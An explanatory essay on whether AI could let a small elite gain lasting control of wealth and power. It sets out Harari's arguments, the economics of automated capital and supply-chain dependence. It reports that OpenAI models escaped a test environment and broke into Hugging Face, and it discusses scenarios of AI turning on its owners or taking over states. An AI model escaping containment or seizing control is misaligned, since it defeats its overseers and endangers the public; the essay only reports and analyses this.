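# Could AI create a lasting ruling class? Data, wealth, power and human enhancement

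## What the claim says and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence might give a small group of people control over wealth and government that nobody else could take away. Discussions of this possibility usually focus on people who control large stores of data, the AI systems trained on that data, and related technologies such as gene editing. A ruling class here means a small group that holds wealth and political power, can pass both on, and cannot be removed by anyone else.

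New technology has shifted power between groups before. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from a careers advice charity, mentions the printing press, which helped city merchants at the church's expense, and factory machines, which favoured industrialists over landowners. But merchants and industrialists still needed printers, mill hands and soldiers, who could bargain because they were needed. The worry about AI is that the people who gain power through it might need hardly anyone else.

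Put like that, the claim sounds like a single prediction. It contains four, and each can turn out true or false:

1. Wealth concentrates. A small group's share of income and property grows until everyone else's hardly counts. There is a long way to go: by 80,000 Hours' figures no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. Dominating one market isn't enough either. The economist Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, points out that two private firms grow 60–80% of America's carrots, with almost no effect on inequality, because carrots are a sliver of national income.
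2. Wealth turns into political power. Rich people already buy influence. This step needs much more than that: the holders of wealth would have to get their way on taxes, law and force even when most voters object.
3. The holders become abler than everyone else. They, or their children, think better, live longer or get far more done, so that open competition no longer threatens them.
4. The arrangement becomes hard to reverse. Fortunes have ended in wars and in the hands of spendthrift heirs, and regimes have ended in strikes, revolts, defeats or the death of the dictator. All of these would have to stop working.

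The steps need not come in this order. A group that controlled a country's military AI could seize the state without being rich first, and 80,000 Hours treats such a power grab (a small group taking control of a state or other institution without legitimate consent) as a separate route from the economic one. A ruling class also doesn't have to be talented, so the claim still makes sense without step 3. Every version needs step 4, because without it the claim describes only a rich and overbearing elite that voters can eventually tax or dismiss, which is a very old problem.

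If one step happens, the others become more likely, because money helps people gain political power and political power helps them make money. So it would also be a mistake to guess a probability for each step and multiply them as if the steps were independent.

### What there is to control

"Controlling AI" could mean holding any of five things.

- Data: the text, images, code and records of behaviour from which models learn. Data control is the practical ability to collect data, use it and keep others from using it, whether or not the law calls this ownership. Much of the work is unglamorous labelling and cleaning, and rivals often hire the same supplier for it. One firm, Scale AI, has prepared data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta.
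- Compute: the chips and data centres on which developers train and run AI systems. The owner of a chip and its user are often different companies, which is why the research group behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks the two separately.
- Models: the trained systems themselves. A model is in the end a very large file, so a thief or a generous developer can copy it, which nobody can do with a data centre.
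- Skilled staff, who can resign and take their knowledge to a competitor.
- Distribution: the apps, search pages and office software through which a model reaches its users. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini have each passed a billion monthly users, according to Gizmodo's *Google Gemini Just Hit One Billion Monthly Users in Record Speed*.

Hardly any company holds all five, so power in the industry depends a lot on who relies on whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted the ties between about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were the best connected, though the search started from 36 model developers and so covers such firms most densely. The Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC ranked first for how far upstream it sits, meaning how much others rely on its supplies.

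A supplier in such a position can raise its price or refuse to sell. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes the two by calculating how an input's price affects a product's cost. If the input makes up a share θ of the cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the cost by θ%. Gallium, a metal used in chips, is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so even a steep price rise barely matters to the buyer. But a manufacturer that cannot get any gallium cannot make the chip. China, which produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, began requiring export licenses for it in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The power to refuse matters most for a ruling class, and in this case a state has it and no AI company does.

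### How developers make and sell a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. To make one, developers first collect and filter an enormous body of examples, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run these examples through the model for weeks or months. Whenever the model's output is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. In post-training, staff refine the model on narrower material and reward good answers. Finally, engineers build the model into a product with a chat window, web access and safety filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

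Most companies with a frontier model keep its weights (its trained parameters) private and sell access through an app or through an interface that lets other firms' software send requests to the model. The seller can change the price or the terms, or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone who can get the necessary chips can download the weights and run the model, and the developer can't take back downloaded copies.

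Distillation is a cheaper way to get a strong model than training one from scratch. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Because this requires an existing teacher, distillation alone won't produce a model that advances the state of the art. But it makes a lead harder to keep, even for a company that never releases its weights.

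### What AI can do as of December 2026

The strongest models now work as agents. Given a goal, they plan, operate a computer and correct their own mistakes, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of those companies' research, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Older descriptions of AI can therefore be badly misleading. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence published before December 2025, listed mathematics that needs novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. Full automation, in which machines can do every paid task more cheaply than people, has not arrived.

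The owners also don't have complete control of their systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cen and colleagues found mentions of the incident in 35 documents. 80,000 Hours notes that people who want power may hesitate to seize it with machines that might turn on them.

### Measuring who gets what

Arguments about step 1 rely on three numbers, which can be explained with a small village. Its ten residents all work, and together they earn 100 coins a year. Each gets 7 coins in wages, and one of them also gets the remaining 30 coins from owning the only machine. The labour share, the part of total income paid for work, is 70%. The capital share, the part paid to owners of assets, is 30%. That is fairly normal, since Trammell gives a past range of 20 to 40% for developed countries.

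The third number, the Gini coefficient, measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). Our World in Data's *Measuring inequality* (2023) calculates it as the average income gap between all pairs of people, divided by twice the mean income. The village has 45 pairs. The nine that include the machine owner have a gap of 30 coins, and the other 36 have none, so the average gap is 6 coins. The mean income is 10 coins, so the Gini is 6/20, or 0.3.

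Now suppose the machine improves until the village earns 700 coins, while wages stay at 7 coins each. Nobody has become poorer, but the labour share has fallen to 10%, the owner takes home 637 coins, and the Gini has risen to 0.9. If all ten villagers owned equal parts of the machine instead, each would get 70 coins and the Gini would be zero, even though the capital share would still be 90%. A high capital share therefore produces extreme inequality only if few people own the capital.

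In actual countries, a few people own most of the wealth. Trammell puts the American Gini at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014, so income inequality in the village with the better machine is well above anything economists have observed.

National accounts are more complicated than the village's, and two honest estimates of the labour share can differ by a lot. Some of the machine's 30 coins would go on repairs and some on taxes. For this reason, DiSalvo and York, in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, object to commentators who count everything except wages as the owners' takings. They work for the Tax Foundation, a think tank on tax policy, but their accounting point stands whatever one thinks of the foundation's politics. A self-employed plumber's earnings are also hard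 to classify, because they are partly pay and partly a return on the van and tools. Estimates also differ in coverage. The main official American series leaves out farms, government, nonprofit institutions and some smaller categories, which together make up a quarter of the economy, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Estimating the US labor share*.

As Our World in Data explains, the Gini responds more to changes around the middle of the distribution than at the very top, where a ruling class would be. It also doesn't show whether the same people stay rich from year to year. If the villagers drew lots each year for ownership of the machine, the Gini would be 0.9 every year, but there would be no ruling class. Evidence about inequality is evidence for step 1, but step 4 also needs evidence about who inherits, who can be taxed and who can be removed from power.

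### Ways of being ahead

Step 3 needs similar care, because an elite could outperform other people for quite different reasons.

The most immediate advantage is better AI tools. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) divide this advantage into whether a person can get an AI agent at all, how good the agent is, and how many the person can run. They emphasize the number of agents. Someone who directs thousands of them is more like an employer with a large staff than a person with a good calculator, and the agents may also bargain directly against other people's agents. But this advantage is external to the person, and it shrinks when the same agents become cheap. Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that wide access could narrow existing gaps by giving everyone help that used to require an expensive professional.

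Biological enhancements would be part of the person, so nobody could cancel them the way a company cancels an account, and some would pass to the next generation. Embryo selection uses genetic tests to choose which IVF embryo to implant, without changing its genes, while gene editing changes the genes themselves. Both would be slow ways to build a dynasty, because a child born in 2026 will not be running much before the 2050s, and human ability may count for less by then.

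Controlling the rules requires no special ability. People who set inheritance taxes, decide who may buy the strongest AI models or define what counts as a monopoly can keep their position even if they are mediocre at everything else. Outsiders can easily mistake this control for superior ability, because those who control the rules can also reserve the best tools and clinics for themselves.

### Four views

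The historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines the owners of data upgrading themselves through biotechnology while many others sink into a "useless class" of people whom the economic and political system no longer needs. Trammell and Patel argue from economics that once machines can fully replace workers, nearly everything will end up with those who start out rich and save the most, unless governments tax capital heavily and worldwide. 80,000 Hours sees the danger as mainly political, because rulers who can rely on machines for revenue, work and fighting lose much of their reason to care what the population wants. Sceptics expect competition, open-weight models, elections and courts to keep wealth and power spread out. Some also doubt that human work will lose its value even if machines can do it. Trammell explores this possibility in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, using the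 example of a concert, which audiences value partly because people are playing.

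## Harari's argument: data owners, a useless class and an upgraded elite

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian who became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of the human species. His argument about a new ruling class comes mainly from two later books, *Homo Deus* (2016) and *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (2018), and from speeches at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2018 and 2020. In *Nexus* (2024), he moved away from an important part of the argument.

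Harari never sets out the whole argument in one place, but the pieces fit together as five premises:

1. The most important asset used to be land, and later it was machines. Now it is data, so the people who control data will have the kind of power that landlords and factory owners once had.
2. AI is taking over cognitive work, as machines took over manual work, and humans have no third kind of skill to fall back on.
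3. People whom the economy and the army no longer need will also lose their political power.
4. Anyone with enough data, computing power and biological knowledge can "hack" other people, which means understanding them better than they understand themselves and steering what they do.
5. The rich will buy biological upgrades, and differences of class will turn into differences of ability that children inherit.

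Harari argues that the elite would rule because the majority would lose its bargaining power. He says little about rich people buying politicians. Hacking and upgrading would then make the elite's rule permanent, since people under constant surveillance couldn't organize a revolt and ordinary people couldn't outcompete an upgraded elite.

### Land, machines, data

Harari's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), an Atlantic essay adapted from *21 Lessons*, describes politics as a struggle over whatever asset matters most. Google, Facebook, Baidu and Tencent were then leading the race for data. They attracted people's attention with free email and videos and sold it to advertisers, but Harari thinks the data they gathered are worth more than any advertising revenue. In a speech at Davos that year, quoted in TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity*, he went further and warned that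 if too few people hold too much of the data, humanity will split into species instead of classes.

Harari wants to regulate who owns data, but he admits that nobody knows how. Ownership of data is harder to regulate than ownership of land, because data can move at the speed of light and anyone who has them can make as many copies as they like. It isn't clear whether the record of a person's DNA belongs to that person, a company, the government or humanity as a whole. Nationalizing data would curb the big corporations, but Harari doubts that people would be better off if governments had too much power instead.

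Harari doesn't consider that if data are so easy to copy, they should also be harder to monopolize than land, because a rival can hold the same records without taking them away from anyone. He also isn't consistent about what the key asset is. In *The rise of the useless class* (2017), an excerpt from *Homo Deus*, he describes wealth and power in the hands of a tiny elite that owns the algorithms, and data ownership isn't part of the argument. The historical sequence of land, machines and data can't establish whether control of data brings lasting dominance, which would need separate evidence.

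### Why displaced workers would have nowhere to go

People have long feared that machines would cause mass unemployment, and so far they have been wrong. Harari accepts this but gives several reasons to expect a different outcome this time.

Harari regards every animal, humans included, as a collection of biological algorithms shaped by natural selection. A calculation comes out the same on a wooden abacus as on a plastic one, so he sees no reason why brains should be able to do anything that computers never could. He also argues that AI doesn't have to match a whole person to replace a worker. Designing a robot hunter-gatherer would be immensely difficult, because it would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and bandage wounds. A taxi driver or a cardiologist does much narrower work, and AI only has to do that work better.

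AI also has two advantages that no human worker can match, which Harari calls connectivity and updatability. When a laboratory develops a new medicine, nobody can instantly teach every human doctor about it, but an operator could update billions of AI doctors in a split second. So it might make sense to replace all the humans in some professions even if a few still outperform the machines.

His main example is chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, teams of humans and computers could still beat computers playing alone, and for several years people took comfort in that. Then the computers improved until the human partner added nothing. In December 2017 Google's AlphaZero, which had taught itself chess in four hours, played 100 games against Stockfish 8, a champion program. It won 28 and drew the other 72. Harari expects the same sequence in policing, medicine and banking,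 where humans and computers will work well together for a period before the humans are no longer needed.

Harari also thinks displaced workers will find it harder to move into new jobs than they did in the past. In a 2017 talk, transcribed in the Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he pointed out that farm workers moved to factories and factory workers moved to supermarket tills, each time exchanging one low-skill job for another. A 50-year-old cashier who has to become a software engineer faces a much bigger change, and may have to retrain again ten years later. This is why Harari's Atlantic essay lists a lack of "mental stamina", along with the shortage of jobs, among the causes of the useless class he thinks might emerge by 2050.

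Harari means that these people would be "useless" only from the system's point of view. In his 2020 Davos speech, *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, he says they wouldn't be useless to their friends and family. In *Homo Deus*, he assumes that new technology will probably make it feasible to feed everyone, and he worries about what people will do all day.

### From useless to powerless

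The third premise matters most to the question of a ruling class, because people without work can still vote. Harari supports it with the history of the welfare state. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built huge systems of schools, hospitals and vaccination because their rulers needed millions of healthy, literate people to serve in the army and work in the factories. He says armies no longer need so many ordinary people, since the best ones now rely on small professional forces, drones and cyber warfare. If the civilian economy goes the same way, rulers lose their reason to spend money on the masses.

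This is also why Harari told the Davos audience that being irrelevant is much worse than being exploited. Exploited workers can strike, but striking gives no leverage to people whose work nobody needs. In the Atlantic essay he compares the revolutions in Russia, China and Cuba with the votes for Brexit and Donald Trump in 2016. The revolutionaries were vital to the economy but had no political power. Many of the 2016 voters had political power but feared they were losing their economic worth, and Harari suggests they were using their votes while the votes still counted.

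People who become economically useless wouldn't necessarily become politically powerless, and Harari gives a counterexample himself. In the Carnegie Council talk, he says he isn't very worried about the Swedes. If millions of them lost their jobs, he thinks, the government would tax the big companies and pay everyone a basic income. In that case, Swedish voters would have kept their political power after losing their economic value. Retired people already have political power without working, although they live in countries that still need other people's work. So Harari's argument needs a further assumption, such as a ruler who can cancel elections, or institutions that slowly decay once nobody powerful has an interest in maintaining them.

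The premise is much stronger between countries. Harari says that if robots put Bangladeshi textile workers out of a job, anyone who expects the US government to tax Google and support them might as well believe in Santa Claus. Bangladeshis don't vote in American elections, so they have no claim on the winners to begin with.

Harari also warns of what he calls data colonies. Britain, Japan and a few other countries industrialized first in the nineteenth century and went on to conquer or exploit most of the world. He fears this could happen again, with a few technology hubs, mainly in the United States and China, becoming immensely rich while other countries go bankrupt or come under outside control. One reason is economic: poor countries lose their exports once it is cheaper to make textiles or cars in California than in Mexico. The other is closer to blackmail. Harari suggests that a foreign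 power could control a country without sending soldiers if somebody in San Francisco or Beijing knew the medical and personal history of all its politicians, judges and journalists, including their affairs and corrupt deals.

### Hacking people

Harari summarizes the fourth premise in a formula, B × C × D = AHH, where B is biological knowledge, C is computing power, D is data, and AHH is the ability to hack humans. Because the three factors are multiplied, the result is close to zero if any of them is. The KGB could follow a man and record every conversation, which gave it plenty of data by the standards of the time. But, as Harari explained in another 2017 talk, transcribed on The Singju Post's *Homo Deus* page, it lacked the biological knowledge and computing power to work out what was going on in his head.

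Harari uses an e-book reader to illustrate how hacking people would work. Amazon's Kindle records which pages people read quickly and where they stop. With a camera and face recognition, the company could also learn when a reader laughs or gets bored. With sensors for blood pressure and brain activity, it could learn the emotional effect of each sentence. Software could compare these records with those of millions of other people, infer the reader's personality, and choose which book, product or candidate to recommend. In North Korea, a compulsory bracelet with the same sensors could report anyone whose body shows anger at a picture of the leader. Harari calls a regime that monitors everybody and predicts their behavior a digital dictatorship.

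Harari's real cases, unlike his imagined ones, don't involve biology. He describes the Israeli occupation of the West Bank, where by his account algorithms search phone calls, posts and drone footage for breaks in people's routines, so that surprisingly few soldiers can control about 2.5 million Palestinians. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a photo of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's translation software turned the greeting into "Hurt them", and Israeli forces arrested him, then released him when they discovered the mistake. He wasn't hacked in Harari's sense, because the software got his meaning completely wrong. A state can evidently use surveillance to keep a population down without understanding anyone's inner life, so this part of Harari's argument doesn't depend on everything in his formula.

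Harari connects surveillance to a broader theory of why democracies did well in the twentieth century. He treats democracy and dictatorship as rival data-processing systems. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship concentrates them in one place. With twentieth-century technology, nobody at the centre could process all the information, which in his view is one reason the Soviet economy fell so far behind the American one. If the theory is right, AI could turn this weakness of dictatorships into an advantage, because machine learning improves with more data. A government that put complete records on a billion people into one database would get better algorithms than a society that respected privacy and had partial records on a million. This theory also needs to be tested separately.

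The rich might be among the losers. In 2020 Harari warned the Davos audience that Stalin's state monitored members of the communist elite more closely than anyone else, and that future surveillance regimes would do the same. So the five premises don't all lead to the same ruling class. If private companies hold the data, their owners rule, but if a dictator holds it, those owners are as frightened as everyone else, or more so. Harari warns about both outcomes and doesn't say which he thinks is more likely.

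### Biological castes

According to Harari, kings and nobles have always been wrong to believe they were better than peasants. The differences were economic, legal and political, so a revolution could remove them. He argues that genetic engineering and brain-computer interfaces could, for the first time, let rich people buy real advantages in ability. He told the Carnegie Council audience that once such a gap opens, it becomes "almost impossible to close".

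Harari has been vague about when the split might happen. In *How humans might divide into a superclass and a useless class*, Smith (2016) reported that he called it "a distant possibility". In his 2018 Davos speech, Harari connected the split with data, reasoning that whoever can hack an organism can usually also engineer it. He doesn't assume that the upgraded people would be admirable, because governments, companies and armies would pay for the qualities they need, like intelligence and discipline, and might neglect compassion.

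The rest of Harari's argument doesn't depend on biological castes. He says himself that a useless class could appear without gene editing. Castes would add biological inheritance, and a dynasty with better brains would be more secure than one that only had more money. Whether anyone can build such a dynasty depends on what genetics can achieve.

### From obedient tool to agent

Harari's argument assumes that the owners of AI stay in charge of it. In 2018 he wrote in the Atlantic that the real reason to fear AI was that it "will probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel." He also expected human intelligence to stay far ahead of computers in many fields for at least a few more decades. At Davos in 2020 he still said he was describing fairly primitive AI, not a robot rebellion.

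Harari had already raised the possibility in his earlier book *Homo Deus* that algorithms might themselves become owners. The law already lets non-human entities like Toyota hold property and sue people, so it might let an algorithm own a transport empire or an investment fund. When a member of the 2017 audience asked who would control the algorithms, Harari answered that humans very likely would in the short term, but that in the longer term authority might pass even from the elite to the algorithms. He later changed mostly how soon he expected this and how much weight he gave it.

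By September 2023, Harari was comparing AI to an alien species that would take away people's power to control the world (Fortune, 2023). In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* (Harari and Gardels), an interview about *Nexus*, he calls AI an alien agent and says it is not a tool.

In 2018 centralization looked like a coming advantage for dictators. According to The Irish Times (2024), in its review of *Nexus*, Harari now thinks that trusting algorithms will likely be more dangerous for totalitarian regimes than for democracies, because an AI could gain control by convincing only the person at the top. An autocrat also can't terrorize an algorithm into submission. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future* describes both a benefit and a risk for such regimes, since total surveillance would crush resistance but the surveillance system might become powerful enough to act against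 the autocrat. SuperSummary's *Nexus*, a study guide, quotes the book as calling dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". *AI futures* (2026), a commentary on the book, concludes that democracies have a better chance of keeping AI under control because they have many centres of power.

Harari gave the latest version of this argument at Davos in January 2026. In Digital Watch's transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he compares AI to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. He then compares AI systems to millions of immigrants who will take jobs, change every country's culture and probably be loyal to a company or government in China or the United States. He asks whether countries will recognize AI systems as legal persons, which would let AI run corporations without human executives or shareholders.

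Later in the World Economic Forum session *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), Harari told a story about early medieval Britain. A king of the Britons hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak, and took it for themselves.

These two comparisons have opposite implications for a human ruling class. If AI systems stay loyal to an American company, its owners would become extraordinarily powerful, and the data colonies Harari described in 2020 would more or less follow. If the systems behave like the mercenaries, they would push the owners aside along with everyone else. But the mercenaries were loyal at first too, so Harari could mean that human elites will rise and then fall, in which case he is no longer predicting a *lasting* human ruling class.

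### How the expectations look in December 2026

Harari's 2018 expectation that AI would always obey has proved wrong. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face weren't doing what their owners wanted. He had dismissed the idea of rebellion because he saw no reason to think that AI would become conscious, but the break-in didn't require consciousness, only a system that pursued a goal too persistently. The incident refutes his 2018 view, but it doesn't prove his 2026 view, because it was a long way from an AI taking over a country.

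He also greatly overestimated how long human intellectual superiority would last. He gave it a "few more decades", but only eight years later AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics. His 2017 talk was more accurate about programming than the later essay. When people repeatedly suggested that displaced workers could write software, he replied that there was no guarantee humans would stay better at it than computers.

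Harari doesn't expect the useless class until 2050, and in January 2026 he said that humans "still think better" for the moment. Labour statistics can show whether income has begun to move from workers to owners.

The claim that humans have no third kind of skill is holding up so far, but the neuroscientist Irene Tracey, who moderated the 2026 session, made a good objection to what Harari concludes from it. People still watch Olympic sprinters, although machines are faster, because they care about the human effort. Perhaps they will care about human books in the same way. Harari replied with a choice between a human financial adviser who has a moving life story and an AI that has no story but gives better advice. Both are probably right about their own example. The future of work therefore depends partly on how much of the economy resembles sprinting rather than investment advice, and we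 can't work that out from Harari's argument.

### Objections, and Harari's reply

Scholars have criticized Harari's science for years. New Politics, in a survey of his critics, quotes the anthropologist C. R. Hallpike dismissing *Sapiens* as "infotainment". The most detailed attack is by Darshana Narayanan, a neuroscientist and evolutionary biologist, in *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022). Some of the errors she lists bear directly on his argument about AI. Others don't, such as his description of chimpanzees fighting cheetahs, which don't live in the same parts of Africa as chimpanzees.

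She denies that a bracelet could read people's emotions. A racing heart might be caused by seeing an enemy, seeing a lover or drinking too much coffee, and nobody can tell which from the sensor data without knowing the context. This problem is serious for the North Korean bracelet but less so for surveillance in general, because Harari's real cases use phone calls and posts, which contain plenty of context, and because a regime that doesn't mind arresting innocent people can tolerate a high error rate.

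Narayanan also objects to the way Harari writes about genes. In *Sapiens*, he asks why, if engineers can make genius mice and faithful voles, they shouldn't make genius humans and faithful husbands. She responds that scientists have linked low activity of the MAO-A gene to aggression, but many people with low activity aren't violent, and those who grow up in loving families very often thrive. This is a good argument against the idea that single genes determine complicated traits, but it doesn't settle whether selecting on thousands of small genetic differences at once could give rich families an edge.

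Narayanan was much less reliable on AI itself. She wrote that algorithms wouldn't take all our jobs or rule the world any time soon, and quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said algorithms gaining cognitive autonomy was "stuff of science fiction" for the foreseeable future. Algorithms haven't taken all the jobs, but within four years they had gained a good deal of that autonomy.

In a 2016 review of *Homo Deus*, the biological anthropologist Simon Underdown doubts that Harari has identified a new kind of inequality rather than a larger version of a familiar one. He points out that technology has always reached some people and not others, and gives the example of HIV, which Western medicine could manage while Africans continued to die of it. Underdown is right about unequal access, but Harari claims that the gap would become heritable and the losers dispensable. Late access to a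 medicine does not do either. If upgrades, like medicines, got cheaper until most people had them, Underdown's view would be the more convincing one.

Few critics attack the premise that elites will stop needing other people. The best challenge came from George Below, an entrepreneur in the Carnegie Council audience, who said that an army has to hold the land it conquers, which takes sentries and a lot of other humble labour, however advanced its weapons are. Harari replied with the example of the West Bank, where algorithms have reduced the number of soldiers Israel needs. That is evidence that a regime can manage with fewer people, but Harari's argument requires that it need almost none. The remaining soldiers still make the arrests, and they can refuse orders. Harari doesn't explain how a regime would get from relying on a small loyal force to not depending on people at all.

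Critics most often accuse Harari of technological determinism, the belief that machines determine how societies turn out. Narayanan accuses him of introducing it covertly. *Homo Deus* attributes the idea that humans are obsolete algorithms to "Dataists", then adds that this idea has already conquered most of the scientific establishment. She found that the footnote cites four books, three of them by non-scientists. She would rather blame "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for the business of monitoring people online and influencing their behaviour for profit. Because companies invented that business, people can fight it.

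Harari has repeatedly argued that technology is never deterministic, since the same trains and electricity served communist, fascist and liberal states. He likes to show a satellite photograph of Korea at night, with the South brightly lit and the North almost black. The two countries had the same people, climate and available technology, but made different political choices. He calls his scenarios "not forecasts" (2017) and "not a prophecy" (2020), and he describes them so that audiences can prevent them.

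That shows he isn't a determinist. It also makes his claims very hard to refute, because almost no evidence can rule out a possibility with no stated probability. He is sometimes more confident, though. In the same 2017 talk he called it very likely that *Homo sapiens* as we know it would disappear within a century or two, and said he was willing to stand behind his prediction that AI would transform the job market. About three years before Covid, he also wrote in *Homo Deus* that the era when humankind stood helpless before natural epidemics was probably over.

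## The economic argument: owners of automated capital end up with almost everything

Harari expects income to move from workers to the owners of algorithms, but he never works out how much would move or what might stop it. Trammell and Patel tried to do this in their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 29, 2025). They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income than the poor and earn higher returns on their savings. Piketty argued that only a big shock interrupts this, such as a war or an heir who squanders the family fortune.

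Trammell and Patel think Piketty's claim that wealth inequality tends to keep growing was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. As long as machines needed workers, rich people pushed up wages by accumulating capital, which limited inequality. If machines stop needing workers, that limit disappears, and differences in saving and in returns can compound for as long as the economy grows.

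### Why accumulation used to correct itself

When workers are needed to use capital, accumulating more of it lowers the return on capital and raises wages. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer is much less useful than the first two. If owners keep buying hammers, each hammer earns less and firms have to compete for people who can swing them. Trammell and Patel compare the owners of capital to a small group who own every oasis in a desert. One owner who digs another well gets richer, but if they all dig until water is plentiful, its price collapses and their combined income falls.

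How fast the return drops depends on the elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily machines can replace workers in production. The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a reply to the essay, describes a case of easy replacement: wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment, and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker. The elasticity is then about 2. Economists often describe production with the formula

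Y = A × [a × K^((s−1)/s) + (1−a) × L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, s is the elasticity of substitution, A is overall productivity, and a is a number between 0 and 1 for the weight of capital. If competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output, it follows that

capital income / labour income = a/(1−a) × (K/L)^((s−1)/s)

Suppose total income is 100, of which owners get 33 and workers 67, roughly as in a real economy. If we choose units so that K/L starts at 1, a is 1/3 and the ratio of capital income to labour income is 1/2. Now suppose capital per worker rises tenfold while technology and the number of workers stay the same. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1 and the ratio falls to 0.05, so the capital share is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%. If s is 2, the exponent is 1/2 and the ratio rises to 1.58, so the capital share is about 61%.

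| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share after the rise | Owners' income (was 33) | Workers' income (was 67) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 5% | 7 | 136 |
| 1 | 33% | 72 | 144 |
| 2 | 61% | 181 | 115 |
| Perfect substitution | 83% | 333 | 67 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, the owners have ten times as many machines but earn about a fifth of their old income. Above 1, more capital increases the owners' share of total income. But workers don't get poorer in any of the four rows. Even with an elasticity of 2, their income rises from 67 to 115, though their share of the total falls to 39%.

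Wages can still fall if the technology itself changes so that machines take over what workers used to do. In a lecture published as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek says automation will probably raise wages up to some threshold, after which they suddenly collapse.

Piketty's account of history requires an elasticity above 1, but most of the evidence points to a lower one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among countries with the latest technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares, as in the first row of the table. Inventors also mostly look for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input.

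The history of growth also suggests that machines have not been able to make more machines without much human help. If they had, each improvement in technology would have raised the growth rate permanently, but growth in the leading economies has been roughly steady for centuries.

Piketty's evidence came from Britain and France. In the mid-twentieth century, both had less capital relative to output than before or since, and their capital shares dipped when, on the standard view, they should have risen. Trammell and Patel point out that both governments were regulating capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite work by the economist Matthew Rognlie in which the pattern reverses once he excludes housing and accounts properly for depreciation and prices. In any case, a dip in two countries is weak evidence compared with the rest.

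### What full automation changes

Under Trammell and Patel's definition of full automation, some people could still have jobs, even well-paid ones. The definition only requires every human product to have a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers don't shift their spending to the human version as the machine version becomes plentiful. Robots would then operate, repair and build other robots, so a shortage of workers wouldn't limit how many robots could be used. In the formula, s rises above 1.

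From there the capital share climbs gradually towards 100%. With an elasticity of 2, capital per worker has to grow a hundredfold to bring the share to 83%, and ten-thousandfold to bring it to 98%. The ten-thousandfold increase takes about 190 years at 5% growth a year, and about 35 years at 30%. The essay gives no dates, and much of the disagreement about how alarming this is concerns how fast a fully automated economy would grow.

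### Which owners

Income inequality then depends on who owns the capital. Trammell and Patel first assume that all Americans hold the same mix of assets and differ only in how much they own. If capital's share of income rose to 100%, the Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 today to 0.75, the current Gini coefficient for wealth.

But people don't hold the same mix of assets. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help make chips, robots or electricity. The land under it isn't worth much either, since the price of the median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Companies are the assets likely to gain value, and of the public shares that American households hold, the richest 1% own 54%, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorest half own 1%. This puts the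 Gini coefficient for share ownership above 0.9.

If everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return, income inequality would settle at some very high level, and the essay uses 0.95 as an example. Trammell and Patel reach their more extreme conclusion by dropping that assumption. If two fortunes start out equal and one earns 5% a year while the other earns 4%, the first is only 2.6 times as large after 100 years. Faster growth makes the same relative advantage produce a much larger gap. With returns of 30% and 24%, the first fortune is more than 110 times as large after a century.

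Saving more has the same effect as earning a higher return. A family that earns 5% and spends a fifth of it grows its wealth at 4%, and falls behind a family that earns 5% and reinvests all of it. In the past, the second family's extra capital would have lowered returns and raised the first family's wages, but under full automation it does very little of either.

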